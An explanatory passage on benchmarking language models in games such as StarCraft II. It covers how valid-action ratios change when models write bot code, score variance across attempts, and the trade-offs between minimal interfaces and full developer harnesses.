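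The valid action ratio means something different when the model writes a program to play the game. The program must compile before it can play at all. After that, a single line of code can check before every purchase that the player has enough minerals. A correct check prevents the bot from trying to buy without enough minerals in any game, but a faulty one may let it repeat that mistake thousands of times.

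Suppose a bot has 90 minerals and orders a Pylon, which requires 100, on every frame until the order succeeds. The game runs at 24 frames per second, so if the last 10 minerals take two seconds to arrive, the bot issues about 48 invalid commands. They all come from one decision, and they may do no harm, because the Pylon starts as soon as the player has enough minerals. A model that gave one order every few seconds would have a much higher share of valid commands but would start the Pylon later.

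It would make more sense to count the bots that compile, the games that finish without a crash and the separate faults in the code. Supply block ratios and spending measures would still work, because they depend on the game state, not on who or what issued the commands.

Writing a bot also tests different skills from playing directly. The program can react on every frame, so the game doesn't have to pause for the model, but the model must anticipate the situations its program will face. Practice seems to matter a great deal, since McPheeters found that the number of practice games a model played against the strongest opponents best predicted its score. With nine models, though, this correlation could reflect something else about the better ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37% while practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

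Results also varied across the five attempts. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for GPT-6 Astra. Playing more games with one bot would not reveal this variation, because it comes from differences between the programs.

### Testing the bare model or the complete agent

Researchers disagree about how much help a harness should give. Some prefer a minimal interface. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), for instance, the model sees only the current and previous states of a map and chooses one of four directions without using code or tools. Others test the model with the software that people would use with it.

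The main argument for a minimal interface is that it makes the score easier to attribute to the model. If the harness lists the legal moves in chess or checks orders in StarCraft II, a weak model can look as though it knows the rules. A minimal interface also gives every model the same conditions, is easier to reproduce and doesn't change whenever a company updates its software. It can reveal weaknesses that will matter when an agent has to work without such support.

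Even a minimal interface can affect scores, because its designers must choose whether the model sees a picture or text, whether it sees earlier moves and how it should format its reply. Without aids, *lmgame-Bench* mostly tested some models' visual perception, and a change in the reply format increased Qwen2.5-7B's success on a shopping task more than fivefold. Using the same interface for every model can also favour those it happens to suit.

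The argument for testing complete agents is that people use them. Zhang, Li and colleagues take this view and treat each pairing of model and harness as a separate competitor. Someone choosing an agent to run a warehouse needs to know how well it manages stock, and has little reason to care whether the model or a program keeps the records. Using tools well may also be an ability that a test without tools would miss.

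A good result can come from the harness as well as the model. One harness may include better advice, a stronger helper model or a larger budget, as when Qwen3.8-Max cost three times as much with Qwen Code. The result may also go out of date quickly.

In its first version, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) ran every model in one neutral harness, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied for first place. In the second version, each model used its own developer's harness. GPT-6 Astra led clearly, and Claude Opus 5.5 was one of three models behind GPT-6.1 Sol. The second version also raised the reasoning effort and changed the scoring and the opponents, and those changes could explain the new order as well as the change of harness could.

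The better approach depends on the claim. To say that a complete agent can do a job, researchers should test it as people will use it and report what it costs. To say that one model is better than another, they need to show that it scores higher under more than one harness, ideally with the same seeds, opponents and budget. A minimal interface is most useful for finding out what the model can do alone, if researchers also try a few different formats.

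Researchers can reuse much of the work from one of these tests in the others. They could run each model with a plain interface, then add one at a time a text version of the screen, a record of earlier moves and a check for invalid actions.
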